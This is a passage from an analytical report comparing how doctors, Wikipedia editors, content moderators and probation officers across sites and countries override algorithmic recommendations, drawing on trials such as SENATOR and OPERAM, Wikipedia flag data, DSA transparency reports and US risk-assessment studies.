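Sallevelt and colleagues point out that SENATOR's 39% is in line with the 39% of signals that OPERAM's teams accepted, but the match is probably a coincidence. The SENATOR ratings left out the criterion about drugs prescribed without a clear reason, which produced 28% of OPERAM's signals and had an above-average acceptance rate. Without that criterion, OPERAM's teams accepted about 33%. The closest comparison is with OPERAM's own team in Cork, which accepted about 58%. The two pairs of experts in Cork gave quite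 different impressions of how much of the advice was good, partly because OPERAM's pair decided whether a signal was worth raising, while SENATOR's pair rated how much it mattered.

### Cork compared with the other five hospitals

According to the thesis's counts, doctors in Cork implemented 255 of the 884 recommendations with known outcomes, or 29%. If the average for all six hospitals was 15%, the other five averaged about 10% to 12%, depending on whether one weights hospitals by their number of patients. This estimate is rough because the 29% and 15% figures may not cover exactly the same recommendations.

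Worse recommendations at the other hospitals are unlikely to explain the gap. Cork's doctors implemented 12% of even the advice that the raters considered irrelevant. If doctors elsewhere had behaved the same way, their rate would have been as low as 10% or 12% only if nearly all the recommendations they received were irrelevant or harmful. Unless the counts differ a great deal, something other than the quality of the advice must have raised Cork's rate.

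Cork had a high rate both in OPERAM, where the reviewers were a specialist team, and in SENATOR, where they were ordinary hospital doctors. Familiarity with the criteria is therefore a more plausible explanation than it would be if we had only OPERAM's results, especially as Cork University Hospital had already hosted two trials of STOPP/START advice in 2011 and 2012. But Cork was also SENATOR's lead recruitment site, and researchers there may have promoted the reports more effectively. The same research community ran much of this work, so the two trials aren't fully independent evidence about Irish doctors.

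Some of the implemented changes would have happened without the software. SENATOR counted a recommendation as implemented if a doctor made the change before the patient went home, whether or not the doctor had seen the report. Hospitals that already review older patients' drugs more thoroughly would therefore have a higher implementation rate. Researchers could measure a baseline for each hospital by running the software on patients who receive the usual care, hiding its recommendations from their doctors, and counting how many the doctors carry out anyway.

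### The person who delivers the advice

The two earlier Cork trials differed in who gave the advice. In one, a physician with three years' specialist experience in geriatric medicine applied the STOPP/START criteria to patients' drugs, and in the other, a pharmacist with four years' experience did. Each put a printed report in the patient's record, and the attending doctors decided whether to follow the recommendations. They implemented 83% of the physician's and 38% of the pharmacist's.

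That gap of about 45 percentage points is larger than any difference between countries in OPERAM, and it arose within one hospital over roughly the same months. The mix of recommendations doesn't explain it. The most common recommendation in both trials was to stop or reduce long-term treatment with strong drugs for stomach acid, and the rates for it were 89% for the physician and 33% for the pharmacist.

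The attending doctors may have listened more to the physician than to the pharmacist for reasons other than profession. The physician spoke to them about every patient for whom there was advice, whereas the pharmacist spoke to them about roughly a third of patients and otherwise left a phone number. The pharmacist's reports also covered many other problems, such as drugs missing from the admission list and interactions between drugs, which may have seemed more urgent. Personality could also have played a part, since there was only one physician and one pharmacist.

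The results still matter for comparisons between sites, because two hospitals with similar software and doctors could have greatly different override rates if a geriatrician presents the software's output in person at one and the other sends it by email. *STOPP/START criteria for potentially inappropriate prescribing in older people* concludes from SENATOR and OPERAM that trained physicians or pharmacists need to explain the software's advice to the attending doctors and judge its relevance to each patient.

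A higher implementation rate doesn't necessarily mean more changes to patients' drugs. The physician chose which recommendations to make, and doctors implemented 376 of the 451 made for 360 patients, or about 1.0 per patient. In Cork, SENATOR's software made several times as many recommendations per patient, and doctors implemented only 29% of them, but this amounted to about 1.25 changes per patient. The physician's advice worked better by another measure, since fewer patients had adverse drug reactions in hospital (11.7%, compared with 21% of those who received usual care). The trials used different versions of the criteria and different patients, so the numbers of changes are only roughly comparable. But a site could raise its acceptance rate just by having someone remove weak recommendations before the reviewers see them.

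### Why doctors left the advice alone

Doctors at all six SENATOR hospitals gave similar reasons for not acting on the software's recommendations. Dalton, O'Mahony and colleagues (2020), in *Factors affecting prescriber implementation of computer-generated medication recommendations in the SENATOR trial*, interviewed 14 doctors and ten of the trial's researchers. Interviewees said that reports often arrived when the doctor was not reviewing the patient's drugs, and that some went unnoticed in a file or an inbox. Doctors who read the reports found many recommendations irrelevant and paid less attention to the next one.

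Doctors' responses to the advice also depended on their authority. Junior doctors often received the advice but couldn't change a patient's long-term drugs without asking a senior colleague. Specialists were reluctant to change drugs outside their own field, surgeons more so than physicians. Many doctors also hesitated to undo the decision of a family doctor or another specialist, particularly when they didn't know why the patient was taking the drug. One surgeon would intervene only if there was "a glaring danger" in a prescription.

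Only some of these reasons involve disagreement with the software. In Singh and colleagues' terms for overrides, a report that arrives at the wrong moment is a workflow problem. A junior doctor who lacks authority may fully agree with the advice. SENATOR's implementation rate does not separate these cases from considered refusals, so the difference between Cork and the other hospitals could come from how reports reached the people who could act on them.

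Dalton and colleagues found no key differences between the hospitals in these reasons, which suggests that the obstacles are common in large European hospitals. The interviews can't show that the obstacles were equally serious everywhere. If reports went unread half the time in one hospital and a tenth of the time in another, doctors in both could mention unread reports. The sample was also small, with only two or three doctors per hospital. All of them spoke English, and most were recruited through the local research team's contacts.

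The same change to a display may have different effects at different hospitals. Dalton describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which two hospitals introduced the same prescribing template with recommended starting doses for older patients. Across both hospitals, the share of doses that departed from the recommendation fell from 72.7% to 67.5%. The improvement was statistically significant in one hospital, at 9%, but not in the other. This is a reason not to assume that a change that works at one site will work elsewhere. It doesn't alone prove that the hospitals differed, since a real improvement may not reach statistical significance in a small sample.

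### Agreeing with a program and following it

The Cork raters' 39% reflects their judgments of whether the advice was important, while the doctors' 29% reflects their decisions about whether to change a prescription. The doctors did not carry out 23 of the 76 recommendations that the raters considered possibly very important. They also carried out three potentially harmful recommendations.

Researchers often assessed IBM's Watson for Oncology, an earlier program that suggested cancer treatments, by its *concordance* with doctors, which is how often its suggestions matched the treatments a hospital's specialists had chosen. Specialists who choose a treatment before seeing the program's suggestion have no suggestion to override. High concordance could mean that the program and the specialists follow the same guidelines, and it does not show what the specialists would do if the program contradicted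 them.

Two hypothetical hospitals show how far the measures can diverge. At the first, specialists independently choose the program's treatment for 90 of 100 patients, and they keep their own choice for the other ten after seeing its suggestions. At the second, an expensive drug that the program recommends is unavailable, so specialists independently choose the program's treatment for only 60 of 100 patients. After seeing its suggestions for the other 40, they switch for the 20 patients who could have an available treatment. Concordance is 90% at the first hospital and 60% at the second, but only the second hospital's specialists change their minds. Their override rate is also higher, at 20% rather than 10%, because the drug is unavailable for the other 20 patients.

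Doctors' rates of agreement with a program can differ between countries because of which treatments are available, what local guidelines recommend or which patients come to the hospital. To measure how readily doctors depart from a program's suggestions, researchers need to record what the doctors would do without the program, then show them its suggestion and record what they do.

### General practitioners

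General practitioners usually know their patients better than hospital doctors do, so they might judge a program's advice more confidently. *Polypharmacy in chronic diseases* describes a tool that the PRIMA-eDS project built for general practitioners. The tool checked whether each drug was officially approved for the patient's diagnoses and looked for doses that were too high for patients with weak kidneys. It also applied 40 rules from reviews of research on older patients and 95 from an existing medical database.

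*Reduction of inappropriate medication in older populations by electronic decision support* reports on interviews with 21 practitioners about how they used a decision support tool. They entered a patient's data in an electronic form and then received a review that could cover missing laboratory tests, interactions, doses and side effects. Their answers can help improve the tool, but they all worked in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, so the interviews can't show whether practitioners in other countries would respond differently.

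The OPTICA trial gave general practitioners the same software that OPERAM's teams had used. *Optimising prescribing in older adults with multimorbidity and polypharmacy in primary care* reports that the software generated 704 recommendations for 133 patients. Implementation data cover only 53 patients, 31 of whom (58%) had at least one recommendation implemented, close to the 62% in OPERAM. The software made an average of 3.7 STOPP/START recommendations per patient, and practitioners implemented an average of one. That is about 27% if the patients with known results had a typical number of recommendations.

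The similarity is surprising, since a specialist team screened the advice in OPERAM. But it may not mean much, because results are missing for most of OPTICA's patients, and the practitioners who reported back may have been those who used the software most.

The practitioners' reasons for declining advice differed from those in SENATOR. They most often said that the patient was benefiting from the current drugs, that the recommendation didn't suit the patient, or that earlier changes had gone badly. General practitioners often left a prescription unchanged because they knew the history behind it, whereas hospital doctors often did so because they lacked that knowledge. These decisions would look the same in a log that records only whether the prescription changed.

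## Content moderation across languages and review centres

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts may stay online. On a large social media platform, a post can go through five steps:

1. A classifier (a model that sorts posts into categories) scores the post for signs of a violation, or another user reports it.
2. If the classifier is confident enough, the platform removes the post without involving a person. A less certain flag sends the post to a queue for human review.
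3. A reviewer removes the post or leaves it up.
4. If the platform restricts the post, it tells the author why.
5. The author can appeal, which leads to a second decision.

A reviewer overrides the system at the third step by leaving up a post that the classifier flagged. Usually only the platform's own logs record this. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to submit a statement of reasons to a public database whenever they restrict a post. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted about 630 million statements from eight large social media platforms for the second half of 2025. But when a reviewer rejects a flag, the platform restricts nothing and has no statement to submit, so the database does not include the override.

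### Flags on 23 Wikipedias

Wikipedia's records are much more open. Every edit goes live immediately, any user can undo it (a *revert*), and someone else can undo the revert. The public page history shows all three actions.

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) used these records to study RCFilters, a tool that adds coloured flags to the list of recent edits. The data cover 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020. A machine-learning system called ORES gave each edit a score from 0 to 1, the predicted probability that the edit was damaging. RCFilters flagged edits above certain thresholds in yellow ("maybe damaging"), orange ("likely damaging") or red ("very likely damaging"). Editors had to switch the tool on, and by default it showed only orange and red. The thresholds differed between editions and changed over time, so an edit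 with the same score could be flagged in one language but not in another.

Flagged edits are worse than unflagged ones on average, so comparing all of them would not show what the flag itself does. TeBlunthuis and colleagues instead used a *regression discontinuity*, which compares cases just below a threshold with cases just above it. If the threshold is 0.60, edits that score 0.59 and 0.61 are about equally likely to be damaging, but only the second has a flag. They took edits within 0.03 of each threshold and fitted this model:

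log(odds of a revert) = a + b·d + τ·F + g·d·F

Here d is the distance from the threshold, and F is 1 for a flagged edit and 0 for an unflagged one. The terms with b and g account for the gradual rise in reverts as scores rise. The jump at the threshold, τ, is the effect of the flag. A revert counted if someone other than the edit's author made it within 48 hours.

| Flag | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
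|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Likely damaging | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Very likely damaging | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81.0% |

These are the model's estimates for English Wikipedia. The first two flags greatly changed what editors did. The red flag's effect is less certain because bots on some editions automatically revert edits at that threshold, so bots may have made some of the extra reverts.

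The model gives each of the 23 language editions its own general level of reverting, a, but estimates a single τ for each flag, which assumes that editors everywhere respond to the flag equally strongly. For the yellow flag, τ is 1.23, which multiplies the odds of a revert by about 3.4. The model would predict a rise from 2% just below the threshold to 6.5% just above it in an edition that reverts little, and from 10% to about 28% in one that reverts more. Because τ is shared, the published results can't show whether editors in one language trust the flags more than editors in another. Researchers could estimate τ separately for each large edition, since Wikipedia's edit history is public.

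A comparison of Wikipedia's language editions would have to allow for who made the edits. The orange flag raised the revert rate from 33.5% to 50.2% for unregistered users, whom Wikipedia identifies only by an internet address, and from 15.5% to 44.5% for registered ones. Editors were already suspicious of unregistered users, so the flag raised their revert rate by less. An edition where unregistered users make most of the borderline edits could therefore seem less responsive to flags even if its editors behave like those elsewhere.

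Even Wikipedia's page histories don't show when an editor has overridden a flag. About 55% of the 2.3 million edits that scored close to the orange threshold, on either side of it, stayed in place. Some editors must have looked at flagged edits and decided they were fine, but those edits look the same as ones nobody checked.

### Automoderator and the editors who reverse it

The Wikimedia Foundation's Automoderator reverts edits by itself, and an editor who disagrees has to undo the revert in public, which makes overrides visible. Lo and Walton (2024), who both work for the foundation, explain in *Automoderator as an Example of Community-Driven Development* that each language community has to request the tool. The community's administrators then control the settings and can switch it off. A public dashboard shows how often Automoderator is probably wrong.

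The foundation's staff estimate a bot's error rate by the share of its reverts that someone other than the original author undoes. This measure misses mistakes that nobody notices. If editors look at only half of the reverts and undo 2% of the total, they have overridden 4% of those they reviewed. A small community could have a low reversal rate simply because few people check the bot's reverts.

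Human editors' reverts provide a baseline. In *Baseline*, a page on the Wikimedia Foundation's public Phabricator task tracker, an analyst calculated that editors other than the person reverted had contested about 3% to 5% of active editors' reverts in 2022. Including reversals by that person raises the figure to 8% to 10%. Two communities with the same behaviour could therefore report rates that differ by a factor of two if they used different definitions.

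According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, other editors undid 6.2% of the reverts made by older, volunteer-built bots on the Simple English Wikipedia and 1.7% on the Romanian one. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that editors would undo about 1% of Automoderator's reverts if it reverted only edits that score at least 0.87.

The apparently large gap between the two bots is uncertain, because the other published percentages imply that the Simple English bot made only about 32 reverts in the week studied. Its 6.2% therefore probably represents two reversals, and the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 21%. The bots may also have had different settings. A Romanian volunteer wrote that his wiki already used the model proposed for Automoderator, with a stricter threshold of 0.95.

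The same analysis shows that a threshold suited to one language can fail in another. The 0.87 threshold came from tests on the Indonesian Wikipedia. At that threshold, Automoderator would have reverted about 580 of 4,508 edits in a week on the Simple English Wikipedia, where people and bots together had reverted 509. A foundation staff member thought the wiki's editors were unlikely to be missing many bad edits, and concluded that the threshold was probably wrong there. A single setting for all languages would leave editors on some wikis with many more mistakes to undo.

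Communities can now also choose between two models. The original works the same way in every language and offers a few preset levels of caution. The newer, multilingual model should catch more bad edits with fewer mistakes, but its performance varies more between languages. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Announce multilingual revert risk model for Automoderator* explains that administrators who choose it set their own threshold between 0.85 and 1, and recommends starting high, for example at 0.99. The foundation planned the change for November 2025 but postponed it to January 2026. Anyone comparing reversal rates between wikis now has to check the model, the threshold and the dates.

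Ukrainian editors had already switched Automoderator off after reviewing how often the original model was wrong. A comparison of reversal rates would leave out a community that rejects the whole tool, even though that is a stronger intervention than undoing 5% of the tool's reverts.

### What large platforms publish by language

Commercial platforms keep individual moderation decisions private, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to publish totals. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. According to guidance from Checkstep, which sells moderation software, they also have to report, by language, how many people work on moderation and what linguistic expertise they have.

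Until recently, each platform reported on its content moderation in its own format. The inconsistent reports made moderation practices hard to compare, so a common template has applied since 1 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025). Large platforms report twice a year, and the first reports on the template were due at the end of February 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

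Trujillo and colleagues checked these first reports. Only four of the eight platforms broke their accuracy figures down by language:

| Platform | Breakdown | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| X | 7 languages | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| TikTok | By country | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
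| Snapchat | By country | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube (users' posts) | By country | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| Pinterest | None | 92% | 96% | 93% |

The percentages are each platform's overall figures. The article is inconsistent about LinkedIn, which it later lists among the platforms that reported by country. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of posts, so it used countries as a substitute. This works poorly where a country has several languages, as Belgium does, or where several countries share a language.

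*Precision* is the share of the system's positive decisions that are right, and *recall* is the share of all violations that it catches. *Accuracy*, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless when violations are rare. If one post in 100 breaks the rules, a system that never removes anything is 99% accurate. YouTube's system was almost 99% accurate by the company's own figures but caught fewer than two violations in 1,000.

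Platforms may also calculate recall differently. Global Dating Insights, a trade news site, reports that TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of these decisions. These percentages match the recall and precision in TikTok's DSA report. If TikTok used the first as its recall, it measured the share of known violations that software handled, which would not be comparable with a recall that also counts undetected violations.

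Platforms tend to automate the clearest cases and send people the doubtful ones, so these figures also don't show how often the flags that reach reviewers are wrong. Facebook's precision is 96%, but its reviewers should probably override much more than 4% of the flags they see. The right share may also differ between languages for reasons that the precision figure doesn't reflect.

Trujillo and colleagues found that the statements of reasons, which could in principle show which decisions involved a person, often conflict with the platforms' own reports. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled no statements as fully automated. X labelled almost all of its statements as free of automation, although it supposedly made nearly all of those decisions on the day the content appeared. Only a platform, or an auditor with access to its internal logs, could calculate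 an override rate, because that requires knowing how many flags people reviewed.

According to Social Media Today, TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down 41% from 6,354 two years earlier. It removed about 104 million uploads in those six months, 94.1% of them without human review. Even the larger workforce of two years earlier had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish, according to Kroet (2024) in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*. A Maltese post could still reach a human moderator, who might have to rely on a translation.

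### Why appeal reversals are a poor guide to overrides

The rate of successful appeals is not a substitute for the missing override rates, because a successful appeal changes a decision the platform has already made, while an override changes the system's recommendation before or instead of a removal. The two rates can move in opposite directions.

Suppose a platform has review centres in Riga and Athens. In each, a classifier flags 1,000 posts, 200 of them wrongly. Reviewers never override a correct flag. Users appeal half of the wrongful removals and 5% of the correct ones, and appeals staff always decide correctly.

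| | Riga | Athens |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that reviewers override | 150 | 50 |
| Override rate | 15% | 5% |
| Posts wrongly removed | 50 | 150 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 25 | 75 |
| Appeals against right removals | 40 | 40 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 38% | 65% |

Riga's reviewers override the classifier three times as often, and because they catch more of its mistakes, fewer of the appeals there succeed. If only 10% of people in Athens whose posts were wrongly removed appealed, perhaps because the form isn't in their language, 15 of 55 appeals would succeed, or 27%. The Athens centre would then seem more accurate than Riga's, although it would still remove three times as many posts by mistake.

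Appeals against automatic removals are a further problem, because no reviewer was there to override the system. The reports also don't connect the stages. Snap's EU report on the common template, *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), has separate files for appeals, automated moderation and staff. Each file gives only totals, so a reader can't trace a successful appeal back to a flag that a reviewer accepted.

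As the last stage of appeal, Facebook and Instagram users can take a case to Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that can overrule the company. The board received nearly 400,000 appeals in 2023 and decided only 53 cases.

### One detector in eight languages and four countries

Platforms' accuracy figures come from their own tests on their own posts. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made a comparison on equal terms, using random samples of all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022. The samples contained 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English. Three trained people labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, using the same written definitions. The researchers then ran several publicly available detectors on the samples.

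One of these was Google's Perspective, which companies and researchers use to score how toxic a text is. Tonneau and colleagues measured its *average precision*, roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over all possible thresholds.

| Language | Average precision | Country | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 37.7% | India | 42.9% |
| Spanish | 34.1% | United States | 12.3% |
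| German | 18.8% | Kenya | 9.1% |
| Portuguese | 14.5% | Nigeria | 8.6% |
| Indonesian | 11.1% | | |
| Arabic | 10.2% | | |
| English | 10.1% | | |
| Turkish (not officially supported) | 6.5% | | |

Reviewers with identical habits would override this detector more often in Arabic than in French. If 37.7% of its flags are correct in French and 10.2% in Arabic, reviewers who override 90% of incorrect flags and 10% of correct ones would override about 60% of all flags in French and 82% in Arabic.

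Such gaps can arise even if the detector works equally well in each language, because a larger share of its flags will be wrong where violations are rarer. Hateful tweets made up 1.7% of the Indian sample and 0.2% of the Kenyan one. If a detector caught half of the hateful tweets in both countries and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, 46% of its Indian flags and 9% of its Kenyan flags would be correct, which is close to what Perspective achieved.

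Detectors also differed on the same Nigerian tweets, where a classifier built for Nigeria reached 30.9% and Perspective reached 8.6%. Part of that advantage may come from the labels, since HateDay's guidelines drew on the definition of hate speech used to train the Nigerian classifier. Tonneau and colleagues also found that detectors did better where the kinds of hate that researchers had studied matched the kinds that people posted. For example, attacks on political groups were common in many of the samples but rare in the research datasets.

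The workload would also differ. To catch more than 80% of hateful tweets, reviewers would have to check at least 10% of all tweets, which on that day meant 19,300 in Kenya and 5.1 million in English. Turkish reviewers who checked the same share would catch only about 40% of hateful tweets.

These exact numbers are out of date. The researchers chose the detectors in August 2024, and the general-purpose language models among them were small. The Kenyan figure is also imprecise because the sample contained only 31 hateful tweets. Platforms have private detectors that may be much better, but their detectors have had serious problems in some languages too. Lien and Vishwanath's *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* cites an internal Facebook document according to which algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic misclassified posts 77% of the time in the Middle East and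 North Africa.

Detectors also miss violations, and an override rate doesn't count posts that never reach a reviewer. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025), which draws on interviews with 22 specialists in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, reports that software often reduces words to a stem before analysing them. In Tamil, this can turn a word for a body part that is common in sexual harassment into the word for "sprout", so the detector misses it. A Tamil team might have a low override rate because the few posts it receives are obvious violations, while the rest of the abuse stays online.

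### Global rules and local rules

Reviewers in two countries may also disagree with the same flag because they have different rules. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, compared how platforms moderate the same four languages. They interviewed moderators, company staff and users, and identified three approaches:

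| Approach | Platforms | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Meta, X, YouTube | Nearly the same rules for every user, with temporary exceptions for elections and crises |
| Local | TikTok, Reddit, Quora, ShareChat | Some rules vary with regional or national norms |
| Multi-country | JamiiForums | Moderation follows each country's laws and culture, even where countries share a language |

TikTok's moderators said that, under local rules, they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow the same video from Tunisia. They also said Kenyans could post about khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant, but moderators had to remove such videos if they came from Tanzania. If a classifier flagged the same khat video in both countries, a moderator who followed the rules would override the flag in Kenya and accept it in Tanzania. If auditors expected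 the same decision in both countries, they would wrongly record one of these decisions as a mistake.

Local rules also cause mistakes. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they often forgot which interpretation applied to which region, and some couldn't recall the differences during the interviews. The moderators found global rules easier to learn.

But moderators who follow the same rules can still make different decisions. Moderators of Quechua, a group of Indigenous languages in the Andes, worked from a policy that the company had translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. The policy included offensive terms that meant nothing in Quechua, while some harmful Quechua posts stayed up because their terms had no Spanish equivalent. Tamil users complained that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because the American rules didn't list caste as a protected characteristic.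 A moderator who recognised the abuse could not remove it without departing from the rules.

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, gives moderators content in their own variety of Swahili and relies less on automation. Elswah and colleagues found that its users were highly satisfied but questioned whether the approach would work on a larger scale, since the forum has only about three million users.

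### What is known about individual review centres

Most large platforms outsource much of their human review. For the languages they studied, Elswah and colleagues identified four main contractors: Teleperformance, Majorel (which Teleperformance later bought), Sama and Concentrix. The centres were in Kenya, Morocco, Tunisia and Peru.

Accuracy scores for comparing these centres do not appear to be public. The DSA requires platforms to report accuracy by language only for automated systems, so a platform can comply without revealing how reviewers at different centres compare. Contracts also often prevent moderators from saying which platform they work for.

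TikTok may be well placed to compare review companies internally, because both Teleperformance and Concentrix have reviewed Maghrebi Arabic content for it in Tunisia. If their moderators handle similar posts under the same rules, a difference in their decisions couldn't be due to country or language. It would more likely come from hiring, training, management or workload.

Workload is one of the few conditions moderators have quantified. They told Elswah and colleagues they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day or lose income. In an eight-hour shift with an hour's break, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds per item. With so little time, reviewers may find it easier to accept the system's flag, but nobody has published override rates for centres with different quotas.

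TikTok's European removal figures probably leave out most of what reviewers decide. If people took part in 5.9% of the 104 million removals in the first half of 2026, each moderator handled about 1,640, or roughly 13 per working day. A moderator who reviewed even 100 items a day would therefore have left most of them up. This estimate is rough because moderators also handle user reports, appeals and other tasks.

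The way languages are divided up also makes centres hard to compare. Contractors for Swahili mostly hire Kenyans, partly to avoid visa problems, so Kenyans review many Tanzanian posts. Tunisian moderators may receive posts from the Gulf in a dialect they know less well. Reviewers' unfamiliarity with the dialect could then raise the error rate for Tanzanian or Gulf posts, even if the centre does well on local content.

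In a survey of 562 frequent social media users, 58% of the Tamil group and 22% of the Swahili group said that a platform had removed or restricted their content. The detectors, the reviewers, the rules or the subjects people posted about could each have produced that difference, so users' reports like these can't show whether reviewers intervene differently.

### The same posts in Taiwan and the United States

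Giving people in different countries the same posts helps ensure that differences in their decisions don't come from differences in the cases. Lien and Vishwanath tried this with four Mandarin phrases from a leaked Facebook document, which also contained Google Translate's English versions. According to the document, Facebook used such translations so that English-speaking reviewers could judge posts in other languages. The researchers asked 88 people in Taiwan whether each original phrase broke a platform's rules on matters such as hate speech and violent content, and asked 175 people in the United States the same question about the translations.

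Taiwanese and American readers differed significantly on three of the four phrases. Taiwanese readers objected more often to a phrase that means "you go die" and to an insult for a devious woman, which Google had translated as "Monkey" and "thief" respectively. American readers objected more often to "Die loyal fans", perhaps because of the word "die".

These differences are weak evidence about national attitudes, because the two groups read different texts. An American who accepts "Monkey" might well object to "you go die". The researchers had accurate translations but didn't show them to anyone in the survey. If they had shown them to a second American group, the difference between the two American groups would have measured the effect of the translation. Any remaining gap between the second group and the Taiwanese readers would have been better evidence of a difference between countries.

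The way the study selected respondents may also have widened the gap between the Americans and the Taiwanese. The study excluded anyone who objected to two or more of five harmless posts, such as a birthday greeting, on the assumption that they weren't paying attention. This removed 36% of the Americans and 12% of the Taiwanese. Some of those people may have been paying attention but objected to things easily, in which case the exclusions made the American group look more permissive than it was.

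The result is still relevant to review centres, because some moderators work under the same conditions as the American respondents. Elswah and colleagues found that reviewers of Tamil posts sometimes received English machine translations that didn't indicate the original language. If reviewers at one centre read the Tamil and reviewers at another read the translation, their decisions may differ even when the post, the flag and the rules are the same.

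## Offices within one country, and the case for national culture

Offices within one country override the same system at different rates, so a gap between countries suggests a national cause, such as culture, only if it is larger than the usual gaps between offices under the same law. Courts and probation services in North America are a good place to measure those usual gaps, because some have used risk scores for decades and many offices work under common rules.

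### How far apart US federal districts are

In US federal courts, a pretrial officer interviews each defendant, completes a risk assessment and recommends that the judge either release the defendant or detain them until trial. All 93 districts have the same pretrial laws, policies and tools. *Place Matters* (Skeem, Montoya and Lowenkamp, 2022) compared officers' recommendations for 149,816 Black and White US citizens between 2015 and 2019. The average recommended detention rate was 55%, with a standard deviation between districts of 12 percentage points. The rate was between 43% and 67% in 53 districts and outside that range in about 30.

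These figures give a rough benchmark. If the standard deviation among offices in one country is typically 12 points, the highest and lowest of four randomly chosen offices will differ by about 25 points on average. The four OPERAM hospitals, each in a different country, differed by 26 to 28 points before adjustment. The benchmark is only rough because detention recommendations are not overrides and the district figures include differences between defendants. Still, a gap like OPERAM's could arise among four offices in the same country.

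Skeem and colleagues were mainly interested in racial disparities. They divided the share of Black defendants whom officers recommended detaining by the share of White defendants. The median ratio for the system was 1.34, but in about ten districts it was above 2. Ratios tended to be higher where officers recommended detention less often (a correlation of −0.41). Skeem and colleagues suggest that officers in those districts have more decisions to make about who can safely go free, which leaves more room for disparities.

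Part of this correlation comes from how the ratio is calculated. If officers recommend detaining 70% of White and 80% of Black defendants, the Black-to-White ratio is 1.14. If they recommend detaining 30% and 40%, the gap is still 10 points but the ratio is 1.33. If they recommend detaining 90% of White defendants, the ratio can't exceed 1.11. So the result is weak evidence that disparities grow when officers exercise more discretion.

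A region's reputation can be a poor guide to its disparities. When Skeem and colleagues took account of the racial make-up of each district's population, nine of the ten districts with the greatest disparities were in the Northeast or Midwest, and eight of the ten with the smallest were in the South. Someone predicting the ranking from the South's history of racial prejudice would have expected the opposite. This second measure also reflects whom the police arrest and prosecutors charge, so it doesn't rank the officers themselves.

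### Probation officers who overrule a risk score

Federal probation officers, who supervise people after a conviction, use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. It converts 15 predictors, such as criminal history and substance abuse, into a score from 0 to 18 and one of four risk levels. People at higher levels receive closer supervision. An officer can override the assigned level with a supervisor's approval, and these overrides are recorded.

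Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people in 94 districts. Officers changed the risk level of 10.6% of them, nearly always upwards, and the new levels predicted rearrest less well than the original ones. If two people are picked at random from those whose levels officers changed, one who was rearrested within two years and one who wasn't, the chance that the rearrested person had the higher level (counting ties as half) was 67% with the original levels and 56% with the officers' levels.

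Much of this loss came from a policy on sex offences, under which officers moved almost everyone it covered to the highest level. When officers overrode the score at their own discretion, the figure fell only from 67% to 63%. Over half of the reasons they gave for these discretionary overrides concerned things the score already measured.

The officers may have been right about the danger and prevented new crimes by supervising people more closely. Cohen and colleagues reject this possibility because the overall rearrest rate was 15% under both sets of levels. But both sets classify the same people, so the overall rate had to be the same.

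Better evidence comes from *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016). Within a year, police rearrested 4.2% of the low-risk people whom officers had moved to the highest level, compared with 4.0% of the low-risk people whose level officers had not changed. The people moved up had more contact with officers, about 3.1 times a month instead of 1.1, which may have prevented some rearrests. But people whom the score placed at the highest level had 3.3 contacts a month, and police rearrested 32% of them. For the officers' levels to have been right, supervision would have had to work extraordinarily well on the people they moved up and poorly on the people the score placed there. Supervision could still have hidden a smaller difference in risk.

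Neither study reports override rates by district, although the records exist, since the 2020 analysis matched people by district. Any comparison would have to adjust for offences, because officers in the 2016 study overrode the level of 77% of people convicted of sex offences and, by subtraction, about 6.7% of everyone else. At those rates, officers would override 8% of levels in a district where 2% of the people under supervision had committed sex offences, and nearly 14% in a district where 10% had.

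Cohen and colleagues also summarise earlier research in Canada and Ohio, which shows how much override rates can vary within one country:

| People assessed | Tool | Override rate | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 259,571 adults, US federal system | Post Conviction Risk Assessment | 10.6% | Up |
| 26,150 adults, Canada | LS/CMI | 16.5% | Up |
| 3,646 adults, Canada | LS/CMI | 6.5% | Down |
| 184 youths without sexual offences, Canada | Youth version of LS/CMI | 41.6% | Up |
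| 11,008 youths, Ohio | Ohio Youth Assessment System | 7% | Not given |

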